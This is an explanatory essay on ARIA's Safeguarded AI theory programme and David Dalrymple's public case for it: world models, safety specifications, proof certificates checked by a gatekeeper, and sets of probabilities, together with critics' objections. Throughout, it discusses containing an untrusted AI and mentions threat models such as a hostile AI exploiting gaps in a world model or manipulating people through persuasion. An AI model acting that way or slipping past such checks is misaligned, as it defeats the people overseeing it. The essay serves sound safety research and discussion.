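# How David "davidad" Dalrymple has explained ARIA's Safeguarded AI theory programme (TA1.1) in public

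## What TA1.1 is and where Dalrymple spoke about it

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative science and engineering in the United Kingdom. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. It aims to give AI systems, and the software and designs they produce, mathematical guarantees comparable to those engineers expect of nuclear power stations and airliners. Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1) is the programme's theory strand. It pays mathematicians and computer scientists to design formal languages in which people can describe how some part of the world behaves, state what counts as safe there, and check a proof that an AI system stays within those limits.

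David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", founded the programme and directed it until early 2026. He had been a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford, a software engineer at Twitter and a co-inventor of the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its directors typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two. They set out a vision, fund teams to pursue it and cut the projects that aren't working. Dalrymple's public explanations of why he wanted new mathematics were therefore also explanations of how he meant to spend the programme's money.

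In December 2022, before he took up his post at ARIA, Dalrymple published a plan called the Open Agency Architecture on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It described how people might safely use AI powerful enough to transform society, and Safeguarded AI grew out of it. Many of his best-known remarks are about that plan or the whole programme, and relate to TA1.1 only indirectly.

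### From world model to accepted proof

The programme starts from an AI that nobody has good reason to trust. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) transcribed part of a recorded interview in which Dalrymple said he was targeting "the critical period in the middle", when AI systems are too capable to be safely connected to the internet, or even to talk to people, but not so capable that containing them is hopeless. He proposed keeping such a system contained and having it develop special-purpose agents, each with a guarantee that holds for a particular context of use. ARIA's call for TA1.1 proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), sets out most of the steps, which are easier to follow with the control of an electricity grid as an example.

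People and AI systems begin by writing a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and responds to actions. For an electricity grid, it would cover how demand varies, how generators and power lines react, and what a controller can observe and change. Since nobody knows all the probabilities exactly, the world model contains a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

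Stakeholders then agree on a specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. This is often an upper limit, ε, on the probability of harm. A controller meets the specification only if P(harm) ≤ ε for every distribution P in the set. Suppose the grid's operators, regulators and customers agree to limit the risk of a blackout to one in 10,000, and the distributions put the risk under a proposed controller anywhere between one in 50,000 and one in 8,000. The controller fails because one in 8,000 is above the limit, even if most of the distributions put the risk below it. According to the call, stakeholders are expected to keep revising the specification as their needs change.

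Next, an AI proposes a controller, the program that will run the grid, together with a proof certificate. ARIA thought the most promising approach was to train a "backup controller" that can take over from an advanced AI and keep the system safe, starting from any state the advanced AI could bring about within a short time. The proof then has to cover the backup, which can be much simpler than the advanced AI.

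A proof certificate can be quite compact. One kind assigns every state of the system a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, under any distribution in the set, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting score. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a supermartingale. A starting score of 0.0001 therefore proves that the risk is at most one in 10,000. Finding a suitable score may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires confirming those inequalities.

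In the last step, the checker, a small program that people can trust, accepts or rejects the certificate. A gatekeeper built around it lets the AI act only when the proof passes. People don't have to understand how the AI found its answer, but they do have to trust the world model and the specification, because the checker cannot verify that the model matches reality or that the specification matches what they want.

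The call's most ambitious goal is a composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe, which a global network of safeguarding AIs would use to restrain other AIs and one another. Matteo Capucci, a TA1.1 researcher who replied to Baez's post, described the work more modestly, as "next-gen control theory" for processes such as grid balancing. He said that category theorists in the programme were mostly combining existing techniques, and that the novelty was in doing so all at once. The same mathematics could serve both goals, but success on a power grid, whose parts engineers already know well, would be weak evidence that anyone could do the same for a civilisation.

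### The call of April 2024

The programme originally had three technical areas. TA1 was to build the tools, with TA1.1 supplying the theory, TA1.2 the software and TA1.3 the interface. TA2 was to train AI systems to write models and find proofs, and TA3 was to try the results in real industries. After a two-day workshop in Birmingham in March 2024, Dalrymple explained how these areas fitted together in ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), which carries his name. The report describes every other area as depending on the language TA1.1 defines: TA1.2 implements it, TA1.3 gives people a way to use it, TA2 trains AIs to work in it, and TA3 solves problems with it.

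The workshop was also an attempt to create a new research community. Dalrymple centred the invitations on applied category theory, which uses an abstract branch of mathematics to study how systems fit together, and added people from formal verification, machine learning and AI safety. Participants voted with their eyes closed on which topics to pursue, then spent hours on them in small groups. Each group was meant to agree on whether one research problem was tractable for one or a few students working for three months to two years. Dalrymple left convinced that several directions were ready to pursue, and ARIA published the call on 11 April.

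ARIA offered up to £3.5 million in total for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It explained that it was starting with TA1.1 because "the bulk of our programme thesis" depended on whether work there gained traction. This order is sensible for a risky idea, because a failure in the theory would show up before anyone had paid for the rest. Dalrymple's programme thesis originally put the applications strand last. In an updated version, ARIA (2024) moved that strand to directly after TA1.1 in response to feedback that the programme needed to understand its users early.

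ARIA wanted this work to lead to a single dissertation-length document defining the languages, covering both their syntax (which expressions are allowed) and their semantics (what those expressions mean). The other technical areas would use it as their reference. ARIA planned to pick one lead author while reviewing the first phase, and to have the document written in a second phase from September 2025 to September 2026. The estimated budget for this second phase, which would merge the many approaches explored earlier, was £1.9 million, less than the budget for exploring them.

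ARIA asked each applicant to address a subproblem that was "plausibly critical" to the overall problem, and supplied a long technical wish list to choose from. Applicants had to compare two or three approaches to their subproblem and state success criteria precise enough, in principle, to encode in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. ARIA would survey the funded researchers confidentially twice a year, asking among other things whether teams were using one another's results. All the work had to be open source and free of patents. ARIA was due to tell applicants the outcome on 10 July 2024.

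ARIA backed 22 projects, and the descriptions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* show how widely their starting points differed. Mirco Giacobbe's team at the University of Birmingham aimed to extend supermartingale certificates to requirements about the order and timing of events. David Jaz Myers and colleagues at Topos Research UK worked on a general theory for building models of large systems from smaller models, so that stakeholders and specialists could design and audit a model together. Vanessa Kosoy's group studied what guarantees hold for a learning system whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. The group's tools include infra-Bayesianism, her theory in which an agent works with a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. David Corfield, an independent philosopher, looked for concepts that the other teams could share.

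In August 2026 the list of teams on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marked 15 of the projects as active and seven, including Kosoy's, as closed. Some of the active teams may not have been working on the main project. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that Dalrymple had recently released all but a few teams from it to work on whatever they liked. Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write the central document, by then a 300-page "thesis", by September 2026. Baez was relaying what participants had told him and apologised in advance for mistakes, but Dalrymple later confirmed the plan for the document. He said in a July 2026 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that a thesis of hundreds of pages would appear in September and that useful tools should follow at the end of 2027. By September the programme's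 online notebook, which Ink & Switch hosts, described an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor plant in one modelling formalism.

### The public record

Dalrymple discusses TA1.1 itself most fully in writing, in the programme thesis, first published in February 2024, and in the workshop report. ARIA issued the call in its own name but derived it from his thesis, so it is good evidence of his reasoning, though less so of his wording. The archive of past calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page links to a recorded presentation for TA1.1 applicants but provides no transcript.

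In conversation Dalrymple usually talked about something larger than TA1.1. His LessWrong posts and comments on the subject begin with the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022, more than a year before the TA1.1 call, and the early arguments there are about that plan. On 5 September 2024 he discussed AI risk and the ARIA programme on a podcast, The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024). He gave another long interview on 9 January 2025, for Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025). The part of it closest to TA1.1 is a segment of about six and a half minutes on formalising more of the world. Much of the rest is about safeguards built into computer hardware, mind uploading and his early life.

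The later material dates from a period when his views were changing. ARIA interviewed him on 28 November 2025 for *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), after he had dropped the planned machine-learning strand and widened TA1. Two LessWrong dialogues followed in January 2026, one with Gabriel Alfour, about whether capable minds tend to discover what is good. He then returned to the theory work in the Cognitive Revolution episode, which is the most useful of the podcasts for TA1.1, although its transcript is machine-generated and gets some names wrong.

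X is of little use as a source on TA1.1. Dalrymple posts there often, and The Cognitive Revolution dates his thread announcing "Alignment with Awakening", his newer line of research, to 1 April 2026. But no post of his that names TA1.1 is available to read or quoted in a dated source, so claims about what he tweeted about it deserve some suspicion.

Other people wrote several of the texts that tend to introduce readers to Dalrymple's ideas. A widely read 2023 LessWrong post explained what its writers called his "Bold Plan". A February 2024 post welcomed the programme thesis and added its writer's own reasons for doubting rival approaches to safety, which aren't evidence of Dalrymple's opinion. The person who advertised the TA1.1 call on LessWrong in 2024 had no connection with ARIA. Baez described the programme as a mathematical box for a powerful genie, while Dalrymple, on The Cognitive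 Revolution, compared unsafe AI to uranium that engineers put to work inside a containment vessel. An AI model, Fable 5, wrote that episode's introduction, including its summary of his position.

### The change of director

Dalrymple was still Programme Director when ARIA interviewed him at the end of November 2025. On 30 April 2026 ARIA wrote that he had recently handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge. ARIA does not give the exact date, but The Cognitive Revolution calls his X thread of 1 April his "departure thread", which suggests that he handed over around then. He stayed on as Technical Advisor.

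Ammann had helped to run the programme since before its launch, so her succession was hardly a break. ARIA said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that she had in effect been running it alongside Dalrymple, and promised that the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would not change. As director, Ammann issued a new version of the programme thesis in May 2026, which reduced the programme to two areas, tools and their application to cybersecurity. TA1.1 remained in the tools area, and ARIA now described its task as expanding the range of systems that people can formally model, write safety specifications for and produce proof certificates about. Ammann was directing the project when Dalrymple spoke about the theory thesis that July.

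## Why he said new mathematics was needed

Dalrymple's case for new mathematics starts from the limits of testing. In the programme thesis, which ARIA published under his name, he described two common ways of checking an AI model before release. Evaluators ask it a finite list of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely, or skilled users try to provoke the worst answer they can. Both methods can reveal a danger, but finding none gives little assurance, because the public will use the model in ways the testers never tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions, which testers cannot check one by one.

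A proof can cover every case, but only if there is a precise statement to prove. For some properties of a neural network, that statement can be about inputs and outputs alone, for instance that tiny changes to a picture never change its label. "Nobody gets hurt" is a claim about people and machines, so proving it requires a world model, which experts must be able to read and audit.

The problem arises when a danger crosses from one field into another. Dalrymple's examples were a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. An epidemiologist might model the disease with differential equations, which describe continuous change. An engineer might model the grid's equipment as a Markov process, which jumps at random between states, and a manager might draw the vaccine project as a Petri net, a diagram of tasks that wait for one another.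 A forecaster might write electricity demand as a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices. Even if all four models were excellent, there would be no single mathematical object in which "the chance of a blackout during the epidemic is below 1%" had a meaning, so nobody could state that requirement, let alone prove that an AI met it.

General stochastic hybrid systems, one of the modelling languages on Dalrymple's list, already mix smooth random motion with sudden jumps, and he noted that one elaborate kind of Petri net is equivalent to them. But he found no common language for these and all the rest, with uncertainty and proof built in. ARIA partly blamed the split of mathematical modelling into clusters of researchers "not familiar with each other's abstractions".

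Dalrymple thought the main difficulty was getting a good framework for assembling world models. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum, he said, "I do think that is the hard part, actually!", and added that it was at least the part he endorsed tackling first. He was discussing formal verification in general, not TA1.1 itself.

### Joining models of different kinds

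Dalrymple asked for a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems can write many different descriptions. Differential equations, for example, fix the form of a law of change but leave open what is changing. He did not want mathematicians to compile a master list of everything in the world. The thesis quotes Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton warns AI researchers against building in their own ideas of how the world works.

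The wish list in ARIA's call shows how much he hoped to fit into one framework. It includes more than twenty kinds of model, from ordinary differential equations to games with many players and the generative models behind modern AI. ARIA wanted the language to represent many of them, if not all, and to support several ways of joining them. A system may switch between modes, as a grid does when a power line fails. Two systems may run side by side and have to match where they meet, like regional grids that share a cable. The output of one system may also set the parameters of another, as the weather does for electricity demand.

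People should also be able to prove how two models of the same thing are related. One might match the other exactly, stay within a known distance of it, or be a coarser version that still allows for everything the finer one can do. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave a reason for wanting this in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, their 2023 explanation of the Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple proofread. They wrote that a model of a robot doing a chemistry experiment must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, whereas a model of the same room without the experiment can usually ignore the microscopic level.

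Dalrymple looked to category theory because category theorists describe a component by its connections to other components and the rules for joining them. An engineer can then draw a system as boxes and wires, and interpret the same drawing as a set of equations, a random process or a computer program. As long as the interpretation preserves how the parts are joined, the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. Participants in an early programme workshop asked whether safety proofs about components could likewise be combined into a proof about the entire system. That was an open question, and much of the approach's appeal depends on the answer.

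In its call, ARIA compares the best case for TA1 with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Before Codd, programmers often had to know how a computer had stored data to retrieve it. He proposed treating data as tables, with a small set of operations for combining them, so that people could ask for what they wanted without specifying how to find it. The query language SQL grew out of this, and databases built by different companies came to share the same basic ideas. ARIA hoped for a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge, with uses in climate modelling, insurance and macroeconomics as well as AI safety. The comparison conveys the ambition well but also points to a risk, because TA1.1 set out to accommodate more than twenty complicated structures, whereas Codd succeeded with a single, very simple one.

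A new language also creates problems unrelated to its mathematics. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* warned that it would bring new bugs and have no libraries of existing code. Kolly and Segerie worried that the experts meant to check the world model would struggle to read it. They saw a hopeful sign in AlgebraicJulia, software that tries to make category theory usable by non-mathematicians. ARIA took the problem seriously enough to invite proposals from makers of maths videos and interactive tutorials.

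### When there is no single probability

Dalrymple also wanted the language to handle Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can justify any single probability. The mathematical reason given in the thesis is that some collections of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, so a modeller who insists on using one has to make it up.

After leaving the director's post, he gave a more vivid reason on LessWrong, posting as davidad. He described a choice between betting on heads, betting on tails and taking a bet on a 20-sided die with an expected value of 0.45. Omega, a perfect predictor that appears in many LessWrong thought experiments, has arranged for the coin to land heads exactly when the player bets on tails. A player who assigns the coin any single probability distribution must give heads or tails at least a 50% chance, and so prefers a coin bet to the die and loses. If the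 player instead considers every possible distribution and judges each bet by its worst case, either coin bet might be worth nothing, so the player takes the die.

Some readers replied that a probability distribution covering Omega's policy as well as the coin would solve the problem. Dalrymple answered that any such distribution still implies a single probability for heads, and so leads back to the losing bet. Reasoning directly about how Omega responds to each choice avoids that bet, but he regarded this as already a departure from orthodox Bayesian decision theory. His argument is strong for opponents who react to what you do. It is weaker for a worn-out transformer, which doesn't react, although engineers may still be unsure of its failure rate.

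The following example, which is not Dalrymple's, shows the drawback of this caution. Suppose a controller must run for 24 hours, and engineers know only that the chance of a fault in any hour is between 0.1% and 0.3%, whatever happened in earlier hours. If the chance is p in every hour, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − p)²⁴.

| Hourly chance of a fault | Chance of at least one fault in 24 hours | Verdict under a 5% limit |
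|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (lowest) | about 2.4% | within the limit |
| 0.2% (midpoint) | about 4.7% | within the limit |
| 0.3% (highest) | about 7.0% | over the limit |

The gatekeeper rejects the controller because the limit has to hold at the top of the range. An engineer who used the midpoint instead would have approved it. If the true daily risk is 7%, the engineer would have approved a controller that breaks the rule, though at 2.4% the gatekeeper has rejected an acceptable one. To get the controller approved, the team would need enough evidence to lower the top of the hourly range to about 0.21%.

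In one comment, Dalrymple called paralysis, in which too much caution leads the AI to do nothing, the most likely way for his approach to fail. He thought the AI would still be able to do some valuable tasks, such as using robots to install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings.

The mathematics he preferred for this came partly from infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. As the podcast AXRP (2021) explained, the theory is meant for agents whose true environment may lie outside every hypothesis they can consider, or may be able to simulate them and reward or punish them for what they would do. Dalrymple mainly wanted the theory's way of representing beliefs. A basic version is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that also contains every weighted average of its members. ARIA's call described credal sets as an elegant baseline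 but did not mention infra-Bayesianism.

His preferred version also lets the probabilities in a distribution add up to less than one. He interpreted the missing probability as a contradiction between assumptions and observations. For example, when a sensor rules out some states of the world, the model can mark them as contradictory and continue with the rest. Dalrymple has kept working on these ideas, and in his LessWrong replies he described a much bigger modelling framework "along the lines of Safeguarded AI TA1.1", centred on this notion of belief. He said that designing the syntax was most of the work.

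### Proofs that survive a change to the model

The language must also express the proof certificates that the gatekeeper checks. The typical claim Dalrymple described in the thesis is that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range. He wanted one certificate language to accept many styles of argument for such a claim, so that an AI could use whichever worked. One style divides the possible cases into regions and gives a bound for each. The checker then confirms that the regions cover every case and that every bound is correct.

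A certificate about an AI controller has to refer to the controller itself. In its call, ARIA therefore asks for a language that can handle a neural network with 100 million parameters and still reason about its internal structure. It also asks for version control, which programmers use to track changes to code, so that engineers who revise one component need to revise only the corresponding part of the proof. Otherwise, for a grid that gains new solar panels every week, a proof that took months to find would be out of date almost at once.

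Dalrymple wasn't certain that AI could find such proofs, and the thesis includes a fallback that gives weaker assurance than a sound bound. An AI could instead submit the record of a randomised calculation whose method is reliable in the long run, and the checker would confirm that the random numbers were genuine and the steps valid.

### Safety rules as boundaries

Even with a language that can express any specification, someone must still decide what the specification should forbid. For the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple proposed protecting boundaries, so that an AI would not have to understand everything people value. Kolly and Segerie reported his analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without knowing anything about music.

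In a causal model, a person's boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. People routinely affect one another across their boundaries by talking, trading or shaking hands, and a model of normal interaction predicts those effects. A violation is an influence that this model fails to predict, with bullets and engineered viruses as clear examples.

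Dalrymple thought that rules of this kind would need very little ethics but would also leave a lot out. He accepted that they probably couldn't direct an AI to prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary, but he expected them to work against violence and pandemics.

In January 2024 Dalrymple admitted that advertising and superhuman persuasion were a weak point. Advertisements reach people through their eyes and ears, as normal interaction does, and a brilliant manipulator might use the same channels without doing anything the model would flag. One answer he suggested, in a comment collected by the Alignment Forum, was that highly capable AI should have no mental influence on people except through achieving goals they had agreed in advance. Joe Collman replied that an AI could still manipulate people by leaving information out, and that this was not the level of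 assurance he wanted from something called "guaranteed safe".

Dalrymple had also proposed giving the world model high Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked how that would stop an AI from interfering with people while still letting it do its job. Almost anything useful an AI does will affect what people later decide, so a rule forbidding all influence would also forbid almost all useful work. Boundaries are therefore a much more convincing defence against physical attack than against persuasion.

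### Whether the theory had a practical use

Cleo Nardo's essay *Uncertainty in all its flavours* lists fifteen ways of representing an uncertain belief, from a plain best guess to infra-Bayesianism, and matches each to a structure from category theory called a monad. Nardo wrote of what this meant for AI safety, "To be perfectly frank, I have no idea", and added that there was probably too little time left for such foundational work. Nardo did suggest that a world model of the kind Dalrymple proposed should represent every kind of uncertainty its makers have.

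Dalrymple replied that the work was "highly practically relevant". He wrote that replacing a single distribution with an infra-Bayesian belief could provide the caution needed to verify safety in systems as complex as the biosphere. He also thought it would weaken an AI's incentive to seize control of everything. The fault illustration supports the first point, at least on a small scale, because the risk was visible in the range but not at the midpoint. It doesn't show that anyone can do the same calculation for a biosphere.

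Nardo had also raised a more specific problem that threatened the whole idea of joining models. Infra-Bayesian beliefs about separate parts of the world do not combine into one belief about the whole, even when the parts are unrelated. One example is a fair coin and a switch that somebody sets in an unknown way. If you bring in the switch first, the chance that they match (heads with on, tails with off) is exactly one half. If you bring in the coin first, the mathematics allows the switch to depend on it, and the chance could be anything from zero to one. A language for assembling large systems has to give the same answer whatever the order of assembly.

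The programme thesis calls this difficulty "very inconvenient" and records a suggestion from the workshop to name each unresolved choice so that the calculation could keep track of it. *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, by Liell-Cock and Staton, develops a theory of that kind. Its named choices combine properly and give tighter bounds than the earlier approach. Tighter bounds mean fewer needless refusals, so this abstract work has a practical benefit. Sam Staton went on to lead one of the TA1.1 projects.

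### The infra-Bayesian Super Mario

Someone who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy for half a year left a harsher criticism under Kolly and Segerie's post. They objected to one line in its roadmap, which listed among the projects for the third quarter of 2023 "Building a toy infra-Bayesian 'Super Mario'" and then using the same framework to model smart electricity grids. The commenter had no idea what this could mean, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. The commenter found it worrying that the only part of the plan they knew something about "seems to be nonsense".

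The line comes from an annex. Kolly and Segerie said that Dalrymple wrote much of it and that they edited it only lightly, so the line is probably his, though they did not mark who wrote which sentence. Another reader guessed that the line meant demonstrating the gatekeeper in a video game, and later pointed out that a new ARIA funding call invited prototypes in settings such as Atari games. Dalrymple did not answer in the thread.

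The post suggests a more exact meaning, since it describes a world model in which each state leads to an infra-Bayesian distribution over possible next states. An infra-Bayesian Super Mario would then be a simple game in which the player knows only a set of probabilities for what happens next, and an AI must find a strategy that is safe under all of them. That is a sensible exercise, but it uses little of Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which is largely about how agents learn and what guarantees they can have. The objection is a fair criticism of the wording, but a much weaker objection to using sets of probabilities in a safety proof.

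Dalrymple seems to have understood the theory he was borrowing. When he questioned a technical footnote of Kosoy's about these sets, she replied that the footnote was "just flat wrong" and thanked him for the catch. According to ARIA's list of awards, TA1.1 later funded her agenda, but the learning theory still needed much more work. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees available for infra-Bayesian learning agents are "pretty weak", though its author thought the theory might be getting closer to the problem.

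The missing demonstration is harder to excuse. Reviewing the post later, one of its two authors wrote that after two years nobody had publicly produced the Super Mario example or anything like it. He argued that someone should have built it by then if it was simple, and that people needed to know if it wasn't. Kosoy had told the pair that only three people in the world fully understood her original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism. A small working example would have been very useful for a plan that relied on experts from many fields to read and check the world model.

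## Whether the real world can be modelled and the proofs found

A small working example would also have tested claims on which Dalrymple's plan depended. He had stated them in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Two of them, which he called the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis and the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, became central to TA1.1.

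Model checking proves a property of a system by covering everything the system could do, whereas testing only samples its behaviour. Dalrymple hypothesised that developers could train AI controllers whose behaviour a model checker could bound, even if nobody understood how the controllers worked. People who study the inside of a neural network can usually explain only its most legible parts. A model checker covers the whole network, so whatever it proves is true of the network people will run. Powerful AI could speed up the search for a proof, but only by making suggestions. Bad suggestions would waste time but could never get a false result accepted.

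In the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, Dalrymple supposed that AI could help build a world model that covers enough of the world to get humanity through the most dangerous period, and that a community of people could still understand it as well as they understand existing science. Anything the AI learned that people couldn't follow would be left out. He thought this was likely to be feasible for models of the world but not for the controllers that act in it. In Go, for example, the rules are simple but the best strategies are beyond any human player.

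One reader thought the real problem was how to build an AI that comes to understand things people don't, without it killing them. Dalrymple replied that making the world model would mostly involve consolidating science that people already understood, and that superhuman ingenuity was needed for engineering. He had once criticised the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He now agreed with Russell that people could plausibly make "good enough maps", though probably only with sets of probabilities.

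Dalrymple expected that if any of his hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the proofs, because a missing proof is easy to notice, but less convincing for the world model, because the checker cannot detect a danger that the modellers overlooked.

Another commenter, who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple, restated it using the deliberately odd task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules. People would write a model covering everything from quantum chemistry up to plates, and treat it as a set of possible models. The set would have to be wide enough that any trick by a hostile AI would fail in at least one model, but narrow enough that some honest plan would succeed in all of them. The commenter thought much of the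 work lay in finding this balance, and that if such a balance was possible, there should be a much smaller example. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and said such an example was on his list of things to demonstrate.

### Bounds that are true but too loose

Dalrymple defended the feasibility of the proofs in August 2023, in the comments on his post *A list of core AI safety problems*. A reader doubted that model checking could work for his plan even in principle, because temperatures and voltages vary continuously and a realistic system therefore has infinitely many possible states. The reader mentioned COOL-MC, a tool that queries a neural network state by state, builds a finite model from the outputs and verifies that model. On a large system, such a tool would run out of time before examining every state. Engineers could merge similar states into groups, but then the result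 would depend on how well they chose the groups.

Dalrymple accepted that greater precision takes more computing time. But he thought a computer could calculate a sound bound in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states, and he pointed to interval MDP abstraction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities.) Engineers divide the continuous range of states into a finite number of cells. For each cell and action, they work out the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell from any point in the current one. The verifier then assumes the worst probabilities within those limits, so a crude division makes the bound more pessimistic but still sound.

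Suppose, in an example that isn't his, that a transformer is running at 62°C. Its chance of failing in the next hour is 0.1% at 60°C and doubles with every 5°C above that, so its actual risk is about 0.13%. If the engineers use a single cell from 60°C to 80°C, they have to assume the risk at the hottest point, which is 1.6%. A cell from 60°C to 70°C gives 0.4%, and one from 60°C to 65°C gives 0.2%. All three bounds are correct, but with a limit of 0.5%, using the widest cell would make the gatekeeper refuse to let the transformer run.

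Dalrymple wrote that if the bound is too loose, the AI's proposed controller never leaves the box, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is LessWrong slang for an AI whose abilities grow explosively.) Loose bounds are one possible cause of the paralysis that, by May 2024, he considered the most likely failure. They are also a risk for TA1.1. When ARIA announced the awards, it said that the languages should make it possible to "soundly overapproximate" many kinds of system, which means allowing for everything a system might do and probably some things it never would. Installing solar panels with robots is a sensible task for this approach because many of the hazards are mechanical and engineers can bound them fairly tightly.

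Finer cells require more computation, however. A system with 100 continuous variables and only ten cells for each variable has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than any computer could examine. Dalrymple didn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He wanted powerful AI to search for the proofs instead, and thought this depended on the framework for assembling world models, which he called the hard part.

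Assembling a proof from smaller ones can greatly reduce the number of combinations to check. If the 100 variables fell into 50 pairs that engineers could check separately, each pair would have 100 combinations, for a total of only 5,000. Real components affect one another, so the proof about each has to assume something about its neighbours. On The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026, Dalrymple named assume-guarantee reasoning as one way to do this. Engineers might prove that if a substation and a power line are both within their limits now, each will still be within its limits a moment later. It follows that if both start within their limits, they stay there. The method works best when components affect one another in a few well-understood ways, which a modelling language cannot ensure.

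Another reader of the August 2023 post said that some of the mathematics seemed unfinished, and doubted that anyone would complete it in time or that it would lead to algorithms efficient enough for such an ambitious project. Dalrymple said this was "basically correct", and that "Even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time". His estimate was for the entire Open Agency Architecture and included the deadline, so it was not an estimate of whether the mathematics could ever work. In 2026 he recalled that he had originally allowed five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, had expected 30 to 60.

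### Whether a proof about a model protects anyone

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, described a broader family of approaches to which Safeguarded AI belongs. They wanted AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, proved from a world model and a specification as in Safeguarded AI. In one of their examples, a proof would show that the risk of someone using a DNA-making machine for harm was below a cautious limit. They argued that testing is especially weak against people or AIs trying to defeat the safety measures, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

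A sceptic replied on LessWrong that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and that the world isn't made of symbols. Engineers had used formal verification on a computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could rule out certain design errors for every permitted input, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. The sceptic cited an analysis in which software and programming failures made up about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect verification would leave the other four-fifths.

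The DNA machine is a much harder case. The sceptic argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, perhaps for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modellers would also need to know the state of the body at the start, and a map of just one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also said that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

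Even with a valid proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would still need to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, since the real machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The sceptic concluded that guarantees about physical devices would need intensive and continuous inspection, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that proofs would let people cooperate with very little trust.

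Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that physicists already have a complete account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and machines. He added that designers can choose systems that are easy to verify, so nobody has to verify every possible system. This argument is good for factories and electrical equipment but poor for the human body, which nobody designed, and knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell you the state of a patient's cells. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes in a footnote that starting conditions like these are not given by the laws, and proposes representing the uncertainty about them cautiously.

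Dalrymple's own answer came when Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that relying on a world model seemed only to move his uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple replied that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. Nobody can use one to predict the weather 15 years ahead, but a superintelligent AI might use it to prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Such a proof could rely on a general principle, such as the amount of energy available, and never follow an individual storm. It could also include a neural network's proposed solution to a difficult equation, because checking how closely a solution satisfies an equation is much easier than finding it. (In turbulent flow a small mismatch can grow into a large error, so the proof would have to bound that growth too.)

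This weakens the sceptic's argument, since a safety bound doesn't require a complete simulation. You could make a DNA machine much safer without modelling a human cell, by letting it produce only sequences on an approved list. But the list would exclude almost every new medicine, and loosening it safely would require the biological knowledge that the sceptic says we lack. Dalrymple seems to have moved towards the narrower kind of guarantee. He told Labenz that he would want to verify that a robotic factory making masks for a pandemic made nothing else, rather than verify that a particular genetic code wasn't a virus. That guarantee is more believable than the DNA example of 2024, but it covers far less.

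Adversaries who are better than testers at finding dangerous inputs may also be better than modellers at finding physical effects that the model leaves out. Dalrymple considered this in 2022, when he wrote that an AI might work out that the real dynamics differed from the best theory people had given it. His intuition was that there were few such gaps and that people could fix them. He gave no estimate, and this may be the hardest assumption in his case to check.

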